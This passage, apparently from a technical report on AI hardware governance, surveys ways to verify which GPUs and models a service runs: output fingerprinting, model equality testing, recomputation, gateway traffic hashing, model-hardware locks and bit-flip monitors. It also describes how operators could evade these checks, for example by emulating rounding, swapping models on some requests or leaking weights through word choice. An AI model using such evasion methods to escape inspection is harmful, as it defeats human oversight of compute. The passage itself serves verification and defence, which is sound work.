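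Tee and Happel didn't test this, and the nearest evidence comes from browser updates. Laor and colleagues trained their software on fingerprints from Chrome 80. It was about 90% accurate on other releases of version 80, but only about 60% accurate on version 81, although the GPUs were the same. Training on both versions restored accuracy to around 90%. An inspector could similarly enrol chips with several approved driver and firmware versions, or always measure with the same version.

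A mismatch after an update may therefore come from a genuine chip, so the inspector should repeat the measurement with the original software before suspecting a substitution. A match doesn't show that the firmware is unchanged, since many harmful changes wouldn't affect the race. The inspector still needs the signed measurements from attestation to check the firmware.

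## Inferring the type of chip from a model's outputs

The timing race on the H200 works only if the verifier can run a program on the chip. Many customers can only send questions to a service over the internet, and they have only the provider's claim that an H100 produced the answers. But chips of different types round numbers differently, so the answers contain some evidence of the hardware. This evidence is the platform fingerprint, and using it requires no access to the machine.

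### Rounding and the order of addition

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so it has to round, and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) illustrates this with an imaginary computer that keeps only one significant digit and has to add 7, 4 and −5. If it starts with 7 + 4, it gets 11, rounds this to 10, and subtracts 5 to get 5. If it starts with 4 − 5, it gets −1, and adding 7 gives the correct answer, 6.

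The same thing happens in FP16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip adds 65,504, −65,504 and 1. Adding from left to right gives 1. But if the chip adds the last two numbers first, the result is −65,503, which FP16 can't represent. The chip rounds it to −65,504, so the final answer is 0.

Computing a logit takes many such sums, and chips split the work differently. Most of it happens in matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that these units don't follow the usual standard for computer arithmetic, because rounding properly after every addition would take relatively expensive circuitry. Instead, the units add several products at once and round at the end. With FP16 inputs, the V100 adds four products at a time and the newer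 A100 adds eight.

Different types of chip can give very slightly different results for the same calculation. If a GPU multiplies 0.02 by 0.005 ten thousand times and adds the products, it should get exactly 1. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) reports results of about 0.99999994 on an A100 and 0.99999905 on an H100.

Software also affects a model's outputs, because it can use different routines for the same calculation. Schlögl and colleagues studied TensorFlow, a machine-learning framework that tries several routines on a GPU when a session starts and keeps the fastest. It times each routine only once, so a brief delay elsewhere in the computer can change which one it keeps. One Nvidia P100 produced four different results in 33 runs of the same model on the same input.

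### Platforms with identical results

*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021) ran three image classifiers on nine computers without using a GPU. It grouped computers whose outputs matched to the last bit into equivalence classes. The computers formed four classes with a simple digit classifier and six with each of the two larger models. Two Intel processors from closely related generations were always in the same class.

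The 2023 study covered 75 platforms, 11 of them with GPUs, and found up to 26 different outputs for one model and input. When the platforms were grouped by output, each GPU platform was in a group of its own. However, 39 of the 99 GPU outputs changed between runs, so a tester who compared a single pair of outputs could easily have mistaken one GPU for two different ones.

These groups don't correspond exactly to types of chip. The 2023 study counted the same processor with a different number of cores as a separate platform, and the number of cores could change the output. With 16 or more cores, all the newer Intel processors gave the same result, although some differed with fewer cores.

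Matching outputs do not always identify the chip that ran a calculation. Some software first prepares a plan for the calculation and then carries it out. In another experiment from 2021, Schlögl and colleagues prepared plans on three computers and ran each plan on all three. Each plan produced the same result everywhere, but plans from different computers could produce different results even on one processor. The output therefore depended on the computer that prepared the plan, not the processor that carried it out.

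### Inputs close to a decision boundary

Differences in the eighth digit of a model's output rarely change the class label. In an example from slides by Schlögl and colleagues, two Intel processors labelled a picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. The researchers then searched for a picture on which the model was almost undecided. Both Intel processors labelled this one "shirt", with a confidence of 0.50000011, but the AMD processor labelled it "coat", with 0.49999996. A customer who sees only the label can use such a picture to tell the AMD processor from the Intel ones.

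To make such a picture, a program changes the pixels in small steps until the model's two highest confidences are almost equal. The 2021 study made 100 of these pictures for each of its models. The label differed between platforms for 48% of the pictures with the digit classifier, 12% with a clothing classifier and 3% with the CIFAR-10 model. In *iNNformant* (Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme, 2021), the same team worked on keeping the changes hard to see.

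Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adapted this idea to GPUs. Their program runs the model on two platforms, H and H′, which label the input X as y and y′. It then changes X to increase

L(X) = ℓ(F_H(X), y′) + ℓ(F_H′(X), y).

Here F_H(X) is the logits on platform H, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the logits make a label less likely. Increasing L makes each platform less likely to give the other's label, so the two become more likely to disagree. *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends* (Möller, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) similarly shows how to amplify differences between the mathematical libraries of companies such as Intel, Nvidia and Apple.

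With image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues' method always distinguished number formats on the same GPU and generally distinguished different GPUs. It was unstable with language models because the search has to jump from one token to another, whereas it can change pixels gradually. The search also needs a lot of memory.

### Reading the bits of the logits

For language models, Zhang and colleagues recommend a method that doesn't need specially made inputs. The tester asks the model to generate random words, because its most likely next tokens then have similar logits. For each token, the tester records the 256 highest logits and splits each into its sign, its exponent (which sets the scale) and its fraction (which holds the digits). A classifier trained on outputs from known platforms learns which bit patterns are typical of each platform.

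The researchers tried this on several sets of platforms. In each row except the last, they trained and tested the classifier on the same model.

| What the classifier had to identify | Possible answers | Accuracy by guessing | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A6000 or L40S, with the number format and attention routine | 18 | 5.6% | 83.9% |
| L40 or A40 on a production-style server, with the format, routine and division of work | 16 | 6.3% | 99.1% |
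| L40 or A40 only, on the same server | 2 | 50% | 98.5% |
| AMD MI300X, H100, L40 or A40, with the number format | 8 | 12.5% | 97.3% |
| Number format only, on language models absent from the training data | 4 | 25% | 22.7% to 60.3% |

The attention routine is the code that relates each token to the earlier ones. In the test with 18 combinations, which used 256 requests for each, the classifier averaged 83.9%. It identified all nine combinations with BF16 perfectly, but averaged only about 68% on the nine with FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but BF16 has seven bits for the fraction and FP16 has ten, so BF16 rounds more coarsely. This probably makes the differences between combinations easier to see. The 83.9% may understate how well the method recognises the GPU, since the right GPU with the wrong routine counted as a mistake.

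The server test is closer to real use because the researchers ran SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, on rented GPUs and collected the answers through an ordinary API. The 99.1% result is impressive, but the test included only two types of GPU, from different generations.

The result with the AMD chip is harder to interpret. The model ran on two MI300X chips, four H100s, eight Nvidia L40s or eight Nvidia A40s, so the classifier might have recognised how the server divided the work as well as the type of chip.

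The last row matters most to a customer of a company that keeps its model secret. In that test, the classifier was trained on some language models and used to identify the number format of others. The worst result was slightly below chance. The researchers didn't test whether it could identify the GPU under these conditions, which would presumably be harder. For now, the tester needs a copy of the declared model and has to assume the service is running it. Confirming that takes a separate check.

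### Similar chips, busy servers and missing probabilities

Both of Zhang and colleagues' methods failed to distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti. The two cards belong to the same generation, have a similar number of matrix units, and produced identical results. A provider could therefore replace one with the other without changing the model's outputs. An H100 and an H200 also belong to one generation, so they may be just as hard to distinguish, but the researchers didn't test that pair. An inspector who could test memory size would be able to tell them apart.

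For the same reason, a platform fingerprint identifies the type of chip but not the individual chip, so a provider that replaces a declared H200 with an undeclared one still passes this test. Detecting the swap requires a different measurement, such as the timing race in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*.

Batch size is the most awkward practical problem. A busy server processes several customers' requests together, and the number in each batch changes the logits. Zhang and colleagues found that the reference must use the same batch size as the service, but a customer can't see how many other requests are in the batch. The tester therefore has to collect references for all the common batch sizes.

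The tester also needs the reference hardware, though not necessarily for long. Zhang and colleagues say that every known platform suitable for serving models can be rented. They estimate that each combination requires about 60,000 tokens of output at less than $0.05 per thousand tokens, or at most $3 per combination and $54 for all 18.

Logits are harder to get, since many services return only text. A provider can also hide the pattern by adding a little random noise to the outputs. The tester might notice this if identical requests produced different answers, but the P100 gave different answers to identical requests even without added noise.

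Most of these problems get smaller if the operator cooperates. The operator and tester can agree on the software version, number format, batch size and inputs, and the tester can run the same job on a trusted chip of the declared type. If they have also made the software repeatable, the tester can compare the two chips' logits bit for bit instead of using a classifier. A match still wouldn't prove the chip's type, because another type might give the same result.

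### Identifying the GPU from text alone

In 2026, Wimbauer and colleagues introduced a method that doesn't need logits. They built 30 systems from three types of GPU (the H100, A100 and L4), four serving programs and six attention routines, and ran three small language models on them. The tester sends many prompts, records only the text and gives each answer a score. A classifier then identifies the GPU from the list of scores.

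Some prompts are yes-or-no questions on which the model is nearly undecided. When asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, for example, one model gave "yes" a probability of 49.99% on one H100 system. With a different serving program on the same type of GPU, the probability was 56.22%, so a change of software alone can alter the answer. Other prompts require the model to recall a rare string of characters, find a number in a long text, or repeat a sentence 100 times.

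The results depend heavily on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its next token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one.

| Temperature | Average accuracy for the type of GPU |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 78% |
| 0.6 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 58% |
| Guessing | 33% |

The classifier was trained and tested on the same 30 systems. At temperature 0 there is no randomness, so each system repeated its answers, and the classifier only had to match them to ones it had already seen to get a perfect score. The result still shows that the text contains enough information to tell the systems apart. For one model, 113 prompts were enough.

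Above temperature 0, the researchers collected 50 answers to each prompt and combined the predictions. With 113 prompts, that would take 5,650 requests, although they found little improvement after 10 to 20 answers per prompt. At temperature 0.3, accuracy was 98% for one of the three models and 70% and 65% for the other two. When the reference systems and the service ran at different temperatures, average accuracy in identifying the GPU fell to between 34% and 42%, hardly better than guessing.

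Wimbauer and colleagues also trained the classifier on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests and tested it on batches of 256, at temperature 0. It identified the GPU correctly 97%, 85% or 68% of the time, depending on the model. This suggests that a tester needn't collect a reference for every possible batch size, but 68% is too low to support an accusation.

The method still requires reference systems that resemble the service. The researchers consider this infeasible for the proprietary systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The method is suited to checking a provider that offers an openly available model on a declared GPU, using well-known software.

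### Recomputing a chip's arithmetic in software

Other recent work might reduce the need for reference hardware. Badash and colleagues fed chosen numbers to Nvidia's matrix units to find out the order in which the units add and when they round. They wrote a program that reproduces the results on an ordinary processor. It matched the GPUs bit for bit in all their tests, including products of matrices with 4,096 rows and columns. Khattak and Mikaitis built similar software models for eleven Nvidia GPUs, including the newer B200, and compared them with real GPUs on random inputs.

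An auditor who knows the declared GPU could use such a program to recalculate part of the work and look for any difference. This is a stricter test than a classifier because the auditor can calculate the expected result exactly. The program covers only matrix multiplication, so the auditor also has to reproduce the model's other operations and know how the serving software arranged the work.

In one example, Badash and colleagues report that an L40S and an A100 give different results for the same short calculation, 0 and 0.0020. They also say that the matrix units of these two generations have the same structure, which is hard to reconcile with the example. The example needs clarifying before anyone uses it as a test.

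The same knowledge could help a dishonest provider imitate another chip's rounding in software. That would probably be slow, so it would help to set a time limit as well. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending a GPU large matrix multiplications and checking both the answer and the response time. The researchers say this can distinguish real matrix units from slower emulation with high confidence, although they present their measurements as indicators of use, not proof. The operator also has to agree to run the calculations, which an ordinary customer of a chat service can't demand.

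### How many alarms are real

Suppose a regulator tests 10,000 services, 100 of which use substituted hardware, and the test is right 98.5% of the time whether or not the hardware is genuine. Zhang and colleagues measured this accuracy for telling an L40 from an A40, but a real survey would probably be less accurate.

The test catches 98.5 of the 100 substitutions on average. It also raises a false alarm for 1.5% of the 9,900 honest services, or 148.5 of them. The share of alarms that are real is therefore

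98.5 / (98.5 + 148.5) ≈ 40%.

So most of the accused providers would be innocent, even though the test is rarely wrong, because honest providers far outnumber dishonest ones. The search for hidden circuits has the same problem, since most chips are genuine.

The regulator could retest the flagged services and act only on those flagged again. If the two tests are independent, about 97.0 substitutions and 2.2 honest services would be flagged twice, so about 98% of the services flagged twice would be real substitutions. However, the regulator would miss about three of the 100 substitutions instead of 1.5.

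In practice, repeated tests are rarely independent. If an honest provider uses an attention routine that was missing from the classifier's training data, the classifier may mistake the provider's GPU for the same wrong one in every test. An unfamiliar batch size can have the same effect. At temperature 0, sending the same prompts again may produce the same text. Even on a GPU whose results vary, like the P100 that Schlögl and colleagues tested, the software chooses its routines at the start of a session, so all requests in that session use the same ones.

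If half of the 148.5 false alarms have a lasting cause of this kind, about 74 honest services will fail every time, and about one more will fail the second test by chance. Only 56% of the double alarms will then be real, even though the regulator has done the same amount of testing.

A second test is more useful if it would fail for different reasons than the first. The regulator could ask the provider which software and settings it uses, reproduce that setup on a trusted chip and compare the outputs again. Requesting an attestation report from the GPU would be better still, because the report doesn't depend on rounding.

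## Detecting a swapped or repurposed model

To identify a chip from its outputs, a tester has to assume that the service runs the declared model. That assumption fails if the operator uses a cheaper model instead. Someone may also copy the genuine model to an unapproved device or alter some of its weights in memory, and these related problems need different checks.

### Comparing two sets of answers

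The simplest way to detect that a service has swapped in a cheaper model is to compare its answers with those of the declared model. The tester runs a trusted copy of the declared model, sends the same prompts to the copy and the service many times, and checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same model. Researchers call this model equality testing. It needs only the text of the answers, so an ordinary customer can do it if the declared model is openly available.

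Suppose the declared model answers a certain question with "yes" a share p of the time, and the service does so a share q of the time. For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 90%, the tester needs roughly

n = 10.5 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

answers from each side. In this invented example, p is 60%:

| What the service does | Share of "yes" (q) | Answers needed from each side |
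|---|---|---|
| Runs an unrelated model | 20% | About 26 |
| Runs a coarsely quantised copy | 50% | About 515 |
| Sends one request in ten to the unrelated model | 56% | About 3,200 |
| Runs a very similar copy | 59% | About 50,600 |

Occasional substitution is harder to detect. If the operator swaps the model on only a tenth of requests, the average difference in the answers shrinks tenfold, and the tester needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it.

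Longer answers to many different prompts contain more evidence than one "yes" or "no", but the tester then needs a way to compare whole texts. One common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy. The tester first defines a similarity score for two texts, such as the share of positions where they have the same token, and then calculates

D = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

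If both sets come from the same model, D is close to zero. If the averages are 0.30, 0.32 and 0.25, D is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.12. To check whether 0.12 is unusually large, the tester pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates D, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If 10 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, two identical models would produce such a result about 1% of the time.

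A large enough sample also exposes harmless differences. By the formula above, about 1,340 answers from each side would usually reveal the change of serving software that raised the probability of one "yes" answer from 49.99% to 56.22% in the tests by Wimbauer and colleagues. A careless tester would then accuse an honest provider of swapping the model. The tester should therefore run the declared model on several acceptable combinations of chip and software, measure how much their answers differ, and raise an alarm only if the service's answers differ from the declared model's by more than that.

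### Recomputing answers on trusted hardware

If the operator cooperates, a tester can check individual answers. The operator saves the prompt, the answer and the settings, and the tester reruns the prompt with the same settings and the declared weights on trusted hardware to see whether the answer matches.

The random numbers that a language model uses to pick its tokens come from a starting value called a seed. If the operator and tester agree on the seed, they get the same random numbers. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, and the program picks "yes" if the random number is below 0.60. A random number of 0.47 then gives "yes" on both machines.

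Rounding might change the 60% to 59.99% on the tester's chip. The two machines would then disagree only if the random number fell between 0.5999 and 0.6000, which happens once in 10,000 tokens. If the operator had used a cheaper model that gave "yes" a probability of 45%, the machines would disagree 15% of the time. Over 19 such tokens, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement with the cheaper model, and a 0.2% chance with the correct model. Without the seed, the tester would need about 230 answers from each machine to tell a 60% share of "yes" from a 45% share.

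In a long answer, one different token can change everything after it. The tester therefore feeds the recorded answer into the model and checks each token given the ones before it, instead of letting the model write a new answer. This is also faster, because the chip can process all the recorded tokens at once.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Rinberg and colleagues that used synchronised seeds with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the operator could still vary the output enough to hide about 0.1 bits of information per token, compared with about 17 bits if nobody checked. This suggests that recomputation tolerates numerical differences without accepting just any answer. However, these figures don't measure how often the check catches a cheaper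 model.

The remaining tolerance may become unnecessary. Cankaya and colleagues note that many serving programs already give bit-for-bit identical results when the hardware, low-level routines and batch size are the same. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has published routines for running a large model so that its results don't depend on the batch size, reportedly with little loss of speed. An operator who uses such routines and logs the settings can agree to an exact comparison, which would reject even a slightly altered copy.

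The tester needs the declared weights to recompute answers, so the owner of a secret model has to trust the place where the tester runs them. The operator also has to commit to a record of its answers before the tester chooses which ones to check. Otherwise, the operator could use the declared model only for the answers it knew the tester would check.

### Recording a cluster's traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose such a record for a whole AI cluster. Their Secure Gateway Device sits on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. It hashes all the data passing in and out, and an outside inspector receives and timestamps the hashes. The operator stores the data.

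The inspector later picks a hash and asks the operator to account for it. In one example, a hash covers 150 network packets with one token each. They contain the full 120-token answer to one prompt and the first 30 tokens of the 70-token answer to the next. The operator sends both prompts and answers to a secure facility, which recomputes the answers, rebuilds the 150 packets and hashes them. If the hashes match, the cluster sent those answers, and the declared model can produce them. The operator can't substitute better answers afterwards, because the inspector already has the hash.

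The inspector sees only hashes, but could guess the data behind a hash that covers too little of it. If each hash covered a single token and no unpredictable data such as a timestamp, the inspector could easily try all 200,000 or so possible tokens. The researchers therefore suggest hashing larger groups, for example 100 packets at a time.

Passive splitters on the optical cables let each side watch what the other's equipment sends without being able to interfere. When the device needs random numbers, both sides contribute to them, so neither can choose the result. The two sides therefore don't need to trust the same processor, and they avoid the difficult task of proving that a chip inside the device has no hidden circuit.

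For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, the researchers estimate 1,260 petabytes of operator records a year. Hard drives to store them would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate is meant as an upper limit, since it assumes that the service wraps every token in its own 200-byte message.

Nobody has yet tested the design in hardware. The researchers' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical data-centre connection carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. This gap is less of a concern because other teams have built similar filtering equipment that runs at 100 gigabits a second. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

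The bigger problem is that an operator could hide data in the model's choice of words. At 0.1 bits per token, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full output could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes the operator controls every answer, but it shows why exact recomputation matters. The traffic record also doesn't directly show what the chips do internally. It makes the results of secret work harder to send out, but only if the inspector can be sure the cluster has no other connection, such as a hidden radio link.

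### Tying a model to a device

A genuine model passes all these tests even if it runs on an unapproved machine. Preventing this requires tying the model to the hardware. The two main approaches are to make a device run only models that carry the right mark, and to make a model useless on the wrong device.

Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Systems via Hardware/Software Co-design*, describe DeepAttest, which takes the first approach. The device's provider marks the model by training it a little further with the loss

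L = L₀ + λ × MSE(f − Xw).

L₀ is the model's ordinary training loss, w is a list of averaged weights from one chosen layer, X is a secret table of numbers, f is the mark for that device, and MSE is the mean squared error. The second term pushes the weights towards values from which someone with X can recover the mark. The number λ balances the strength of the mark against the model's accuracy.

A protected area of the device's processor stores the secret values. When someone starts a model, a program in this area reads the marked layer, recovers the mark and compares it with the stored one. It repeats the check at intervals and when the operating system reports a change in the model's memory. If the marks differ, the device stops the model.

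Marking took five extra passes through the training data and didn't reduce the accuracy of any of the four image classifiers tested. The checks added 0.7% to the running time of one large model and 1.9% to that of a small one. Running a model entirely inside the protected area made it about 12 times slower. The researchers used an Intel processor and a simulated protected GPU, so these results don't establish the slowdown on a current accelerator.

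DeepAttest controls what the protected device runs, but a copied model would still work on any device without the check. Further training that disturbed the mark would make the protected device reject the model, so an owner might need a new mark after a legitimate update. The check reads only the marked layer, about 10% to 13% of the model in the tests, and could miss a small change elsewhere. Hashing the whole weight file would be stricter, but the protected area would have to read all of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who extracted the secret mark from the protected area could forge it.

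*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach, with two kinds of lock. A soft lock makes the model inaccurate or slow on the wrong hardware. A hard lock scrambles the weights so that only the right hardware can restore them.

One soft lock involves training a model to work normally in its approved form but fail if someone prunes it further. Pruning sets less important weights to zero, and some chips can skip the zeros to run the model faster. With this lock, the image classifier ResNet18 kept its 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 images, but pruning half its weights reduced this to about 10%, no better than guessing. Another soft lock makes the model fail when someone converts it to a coarser number format. It didn't work between two 8-bit formats, where it damaged the approved version almost as much as the other.

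Creating a soft lock took about one GPU-hour per model on average, and running the locked model adds no overhead. The lock gives only modest protection. Retraining the model that failed at 50% pruning restored most of its accuracy after about five passes through the data, although models locked against lighter pruning didn't recover fully. A device can also imitate the missing hardware features in software, which roughly halved the speed of a 2.7-billion-weight language model on an Nvidia A6000. Soft locks are therefore better at keeping a model off phones and other small devices than at stopping someone with a rack of undeclared GPUs.

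A hard lock turns a measurement of the hardware into a key. Clifford and colleagues considered three measurements:

| Measurement | What it identifies | Size of the key | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles needed to add numbers repeatedly | A family of chips | At most 20 bits | Below 0.1% |
| Rounding errors in a series of calculations | A model of GPU with one software version | Depends on the calculation | About 5% (estimate) |
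| Start-up values of memory cells | An individual chip, if so configured | More than 256 bits | About 5% (estimate) |

The clock measurement gave the same number on an RTX 3090 and an RTX A6000, so a lock based on it wouldn't distinguish them. A 20-bit key has only about a million possible values, few enough to try them all. The start-up values would make a much stronger key, but may not be usable on newer GPUs. A lock based on rounding errors might stop working after a software update, and then the owner's device couldn't open the model.

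Without the key, a hard-locked copy of ResNet18 was no better than guessing, so a thief couldn't simply recover its accuracy by fine-tuning. Restoring the weights took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time each time the model was loaded, and added no time afterwards. This time should grow in proportion to the number of weights, so the researchers' unoptimised code would take very roughly half an hour to five hours for a model with 70 billion.

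The restored weights must still be loaded into the approved device's memory, and anyone who copies them from there gets an ordinary, unlocked model. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the approved hardware from their threat model, and say that none of their locks provides security on its own. For an inspector who suspects the operator, a lock is therefore weaker evidence than a key broker that releases the weights only to an attested machine. Neither helps if the operator has already kept an unlocked copy.

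### Voltage changes during inference

Checking the weight file before loading doesn't protect the copy in memory. An attacker may be able to flip individual bits in that copy, for example with Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. Monitoring the calculation might detect the effects.

Power use is one possible signal of a swapped or repurposed model. *A Unified Hardware-based Threat Detector for AI Accelerators* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2023) introduced UniGuard, which adds a small voltage sensor to an FPGA. When many circuits switch at once, the voltage drops slightly and signals travel more slowly. The sensor measures this delay, and a neural network on another computer classifies the measurements as normal or as one of three kinds of attack.

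The researchers ran Nvidia's open accelerator design, NVDLA, on a Xilinx ZC706 board. Their first paper tested 400 randomly generated models for handwritten digits. A later version, *UniGuard*, by Yan, Qiu and Zhang, added models for CIFAR-10 images. The attacks used images altered to fool the model, images that triggered a backdoor planted during training, and queries designed to copy the model.

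| Result | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.0% | 93.3% |
| Normal traces flagged as an attack | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Backdoor traces recognised | 94.1% | 92.6% |

The overall accuracy counts fooling and copying as one category because both can involve the same kind of picture. With separate categories, accuracy was 87.9% for digits and 89.4% for CIFAR-10. When tested on attack methods missing from the training data, UniGuard recognised 83.1% of a new type of backdoor but only 62.6% of the new fooling and copying attacks.

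The sensor used 0.079 watts, about 4% of the total, and less than half a percent of the chip's logic. When the researchers moved it to three other places on the chip, accuracy fell to between 41% and 48%. Adding some traces from the new positions to the training data raised accuracy to between 70% and 91%. An owner would therefore probably have to retrain the detector after changing the FPGA's layout.

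None of these experiments flipped bits in a loaded model, so UniGuard's detection rate for that attack is unknown. The experiments also don't show that power use can identify a model. In the digit tests, the detector had to output "normal" for hundreds of different models, so it learned to ignore the differences that a workload fingerprint would need. To recognise one model by its power use, a verifier would have to train a detector on that model and on close substitutes, such as quantised copies, and then test the detector on boards not used in training.

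### Counting activity layer by layer

Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, tested a monitor against flipped bits. They cite an attack that reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits. Their monitor uses counters inside the accelerator to record statistics about each layer's results, such as the share of values near zero and the spread of the values. It compares these statistics with a profile of the clean model and uses a small classifier to determine whether something has changed.

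The monitor then looks for the affected layer. For each layer, it calculates

A = (1/k) × Σ |v_j − c_j| / |c_j|,

where v_j is one of k statistics measured now and c_j is its value in the clean profile. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If two statistics change from 0.50 to 0.40 and from 2.0 to 2.2, A is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. The monitor picks out layers where A has risen unusually far above its normal value and resets their most extreme weights to the layer's average.

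Whether a flipped bit can be detected depends on which bit it is. Flipping the top exponent bit of the 32-bit floating-point number 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which disrupts every calculation that follows, whereas flipping a fraction bit may barely affect the result.

| Flipped bit | Detection accuracy | False alarms | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
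| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Fraction | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

The error figures in the last row are ambiguous. If the monitor raised false alarms on at most 15% of clean runs and missed at most 20% of attacks, its accuracy would be at least 80%. But the two figures may be shares of all runs, clean and attacked together. In that case, if half the runs were clean, the monitor would have raised false alarms on 20% to 30% of clean runs.

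In a separate test with ResNet-18 and the image model ViT-B, the monitor was 91.3% accurate for a single random flip, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2%, and 97.4% accurate for eight flips, with a false-alarm rate of 2.9%. If the 4.2% rate applied to each picture, an X-ray card that processed 1,000 healthy scans a day would raise about 42 false alarms. The owner would need to look for repeated alarms or reload the weights and test again.

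The results were weaker for language models, where accuracy ranged from 74% to 95% and repair hardly worked. After 100 flips, repair raised the accuracy of a small Llama model only from 22% to 27%, compared with 67.3% before the attack. It raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.2% to 72.5%, close to the original 75.3%. For an owner who still has a clean weight file, reloading it is better than repair.

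Rahaman and colleagues imitated the counters in software on an Nvidia A6000 rather than building the monitor into a chip. They used a combination of three machine-learning programs to detect attacks. The detection rates don't come from the version intended for a chip, which is a much smaller neural network. Using design software, they estimated that the monitor would add less than 4% to the area of a small accelerator, less than 3% to its energy use and about 10% to the time per answer.

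### A Trojan that leaves the model intact

While a hardware Trojan is dormant, the chip's outputs match those of the declared model, so comparing outputs does not detect it. DeepAttest also misses it, because the unaltered weights still carry the expected fingerprint, and a hard lock opens because the chip gives the correct measurement.

Power and activity monitors have the same problem if the owner records the normal profile on a chip that has already been altered. A monitor might detect the Trojan once it acts, but a payload that changes only the final logits could leave every earlier layer's statistics unchanged. Rahaman and colleagues write that a Trojan inserted during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the chip, including their own. Swarup Bhunia worked on both BARE-AI and the HAMLOCK Trojan, so this concession draws on experience with both defense and attack.

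Recomputation is more likely to work because it checks the answer itself. If the X-ray card labels a scan "healthy" and the same model on a clean chip labels it "needs review", the tester has found a false answer, even without knowing what caused it. The second chip should have a different design and preferably come from a different factory, because a chip of the same type could contain the same Trojan and give the same false answer for the same scan.

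Recomputing on different hardware makes exact comparison harder. Cankaya and colleagues suggest recomputing either on identical chips or with software that imitates the original chip's arithmetic. The software is better for finding Trojans, provided it runs on a different kind of processor, because it could reproduce the legitimate rounding without the malicious circuit. Until such software covers more than matrix multiplication, the tester still has to allow for small numerical differences.

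The false answer also has to be among those the tester recomputes. Suppose an accelerator gives a million answers, five of them false, and the tester recomputes a random 1%. The chance of checking at least one false answer is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Raising that chance to 95% would mean recomputing about 45% of the answers, which few operators of large language models would pay for. Classifying a medical scan takes little computing power, so a hospital could more easily run every scan on a second accelerator of a different make and send any disagreement to a radiologist.

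## Scheduling and interpreting checks on a deployed fleet

An operator with thousands of accelerators can't examine each one closely, so someone has to decide which to check and how often, and estimate how many alarms to expect. For example, a hypothetical cloud company runs 10,000 Nvidia H200s, eight to a server, in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. A US inspector wants to know whether anyone has replaced some of the chips or moved them to China.

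### How many units to inspect

Attestation takes little time and can cover the whole fleet. Opening a server and examining a chip takes an hour or more, so the inspector can do this only for a sample. If a share f of the units are replacements, and the inspection catches a share s of the replacements it examines, then n random inspections find at least one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − f × s)^n.

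With a perfect test, s is 1. A 95% chance of finding a replacement then takes 299 inspections if 1% of the fleet (100 chips) are replacements, and 29 if 10% are. A less sensitive test needs a larger sample:

| Share of replacements the test catches | Inspections if 1% are replacements | Inspections if 10% are replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 29 |
| 80% | 373 | 36 |
| 50% | 598 | 59 |
| 10% | 2,995 | 299 |

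The size of the fleet hardly affects the number of inspections needed. If the inspector never examines the same chip twice, the number drops from 299 to about 294 for this fleet, and it would be almost exactly 299 for a fleet ten times as large. At an hour each, 299 inspections would take one technician about 37 working days.

The table applies only if every replacement has the same chance of being caught. If one kind of replacement always passes, s is zero for it, and inspecting all 10,000 chips wouldn't find it.

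If all 299 chips pass a perfect test, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet are replacements. The fleet could still contain 99 replacements, worth over $2 million at the roughly $23,000 per GPU in Hsu's order. A sample is also a poor way to find a single altered chip. Inspecting 299 chips gives a 3% chance of including it, and raising that to 95% would take 9,500 inspections.

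Repeating the audit with a new random sample each time makes detection more likely if the replacements stay in place. If ten of the 10,000 chips are replacements, one audit of 299 chips has a 26% chance of finding at least one of them, but twelve monthly audits together have a 97% chance.

### False alarms in an honest fleet

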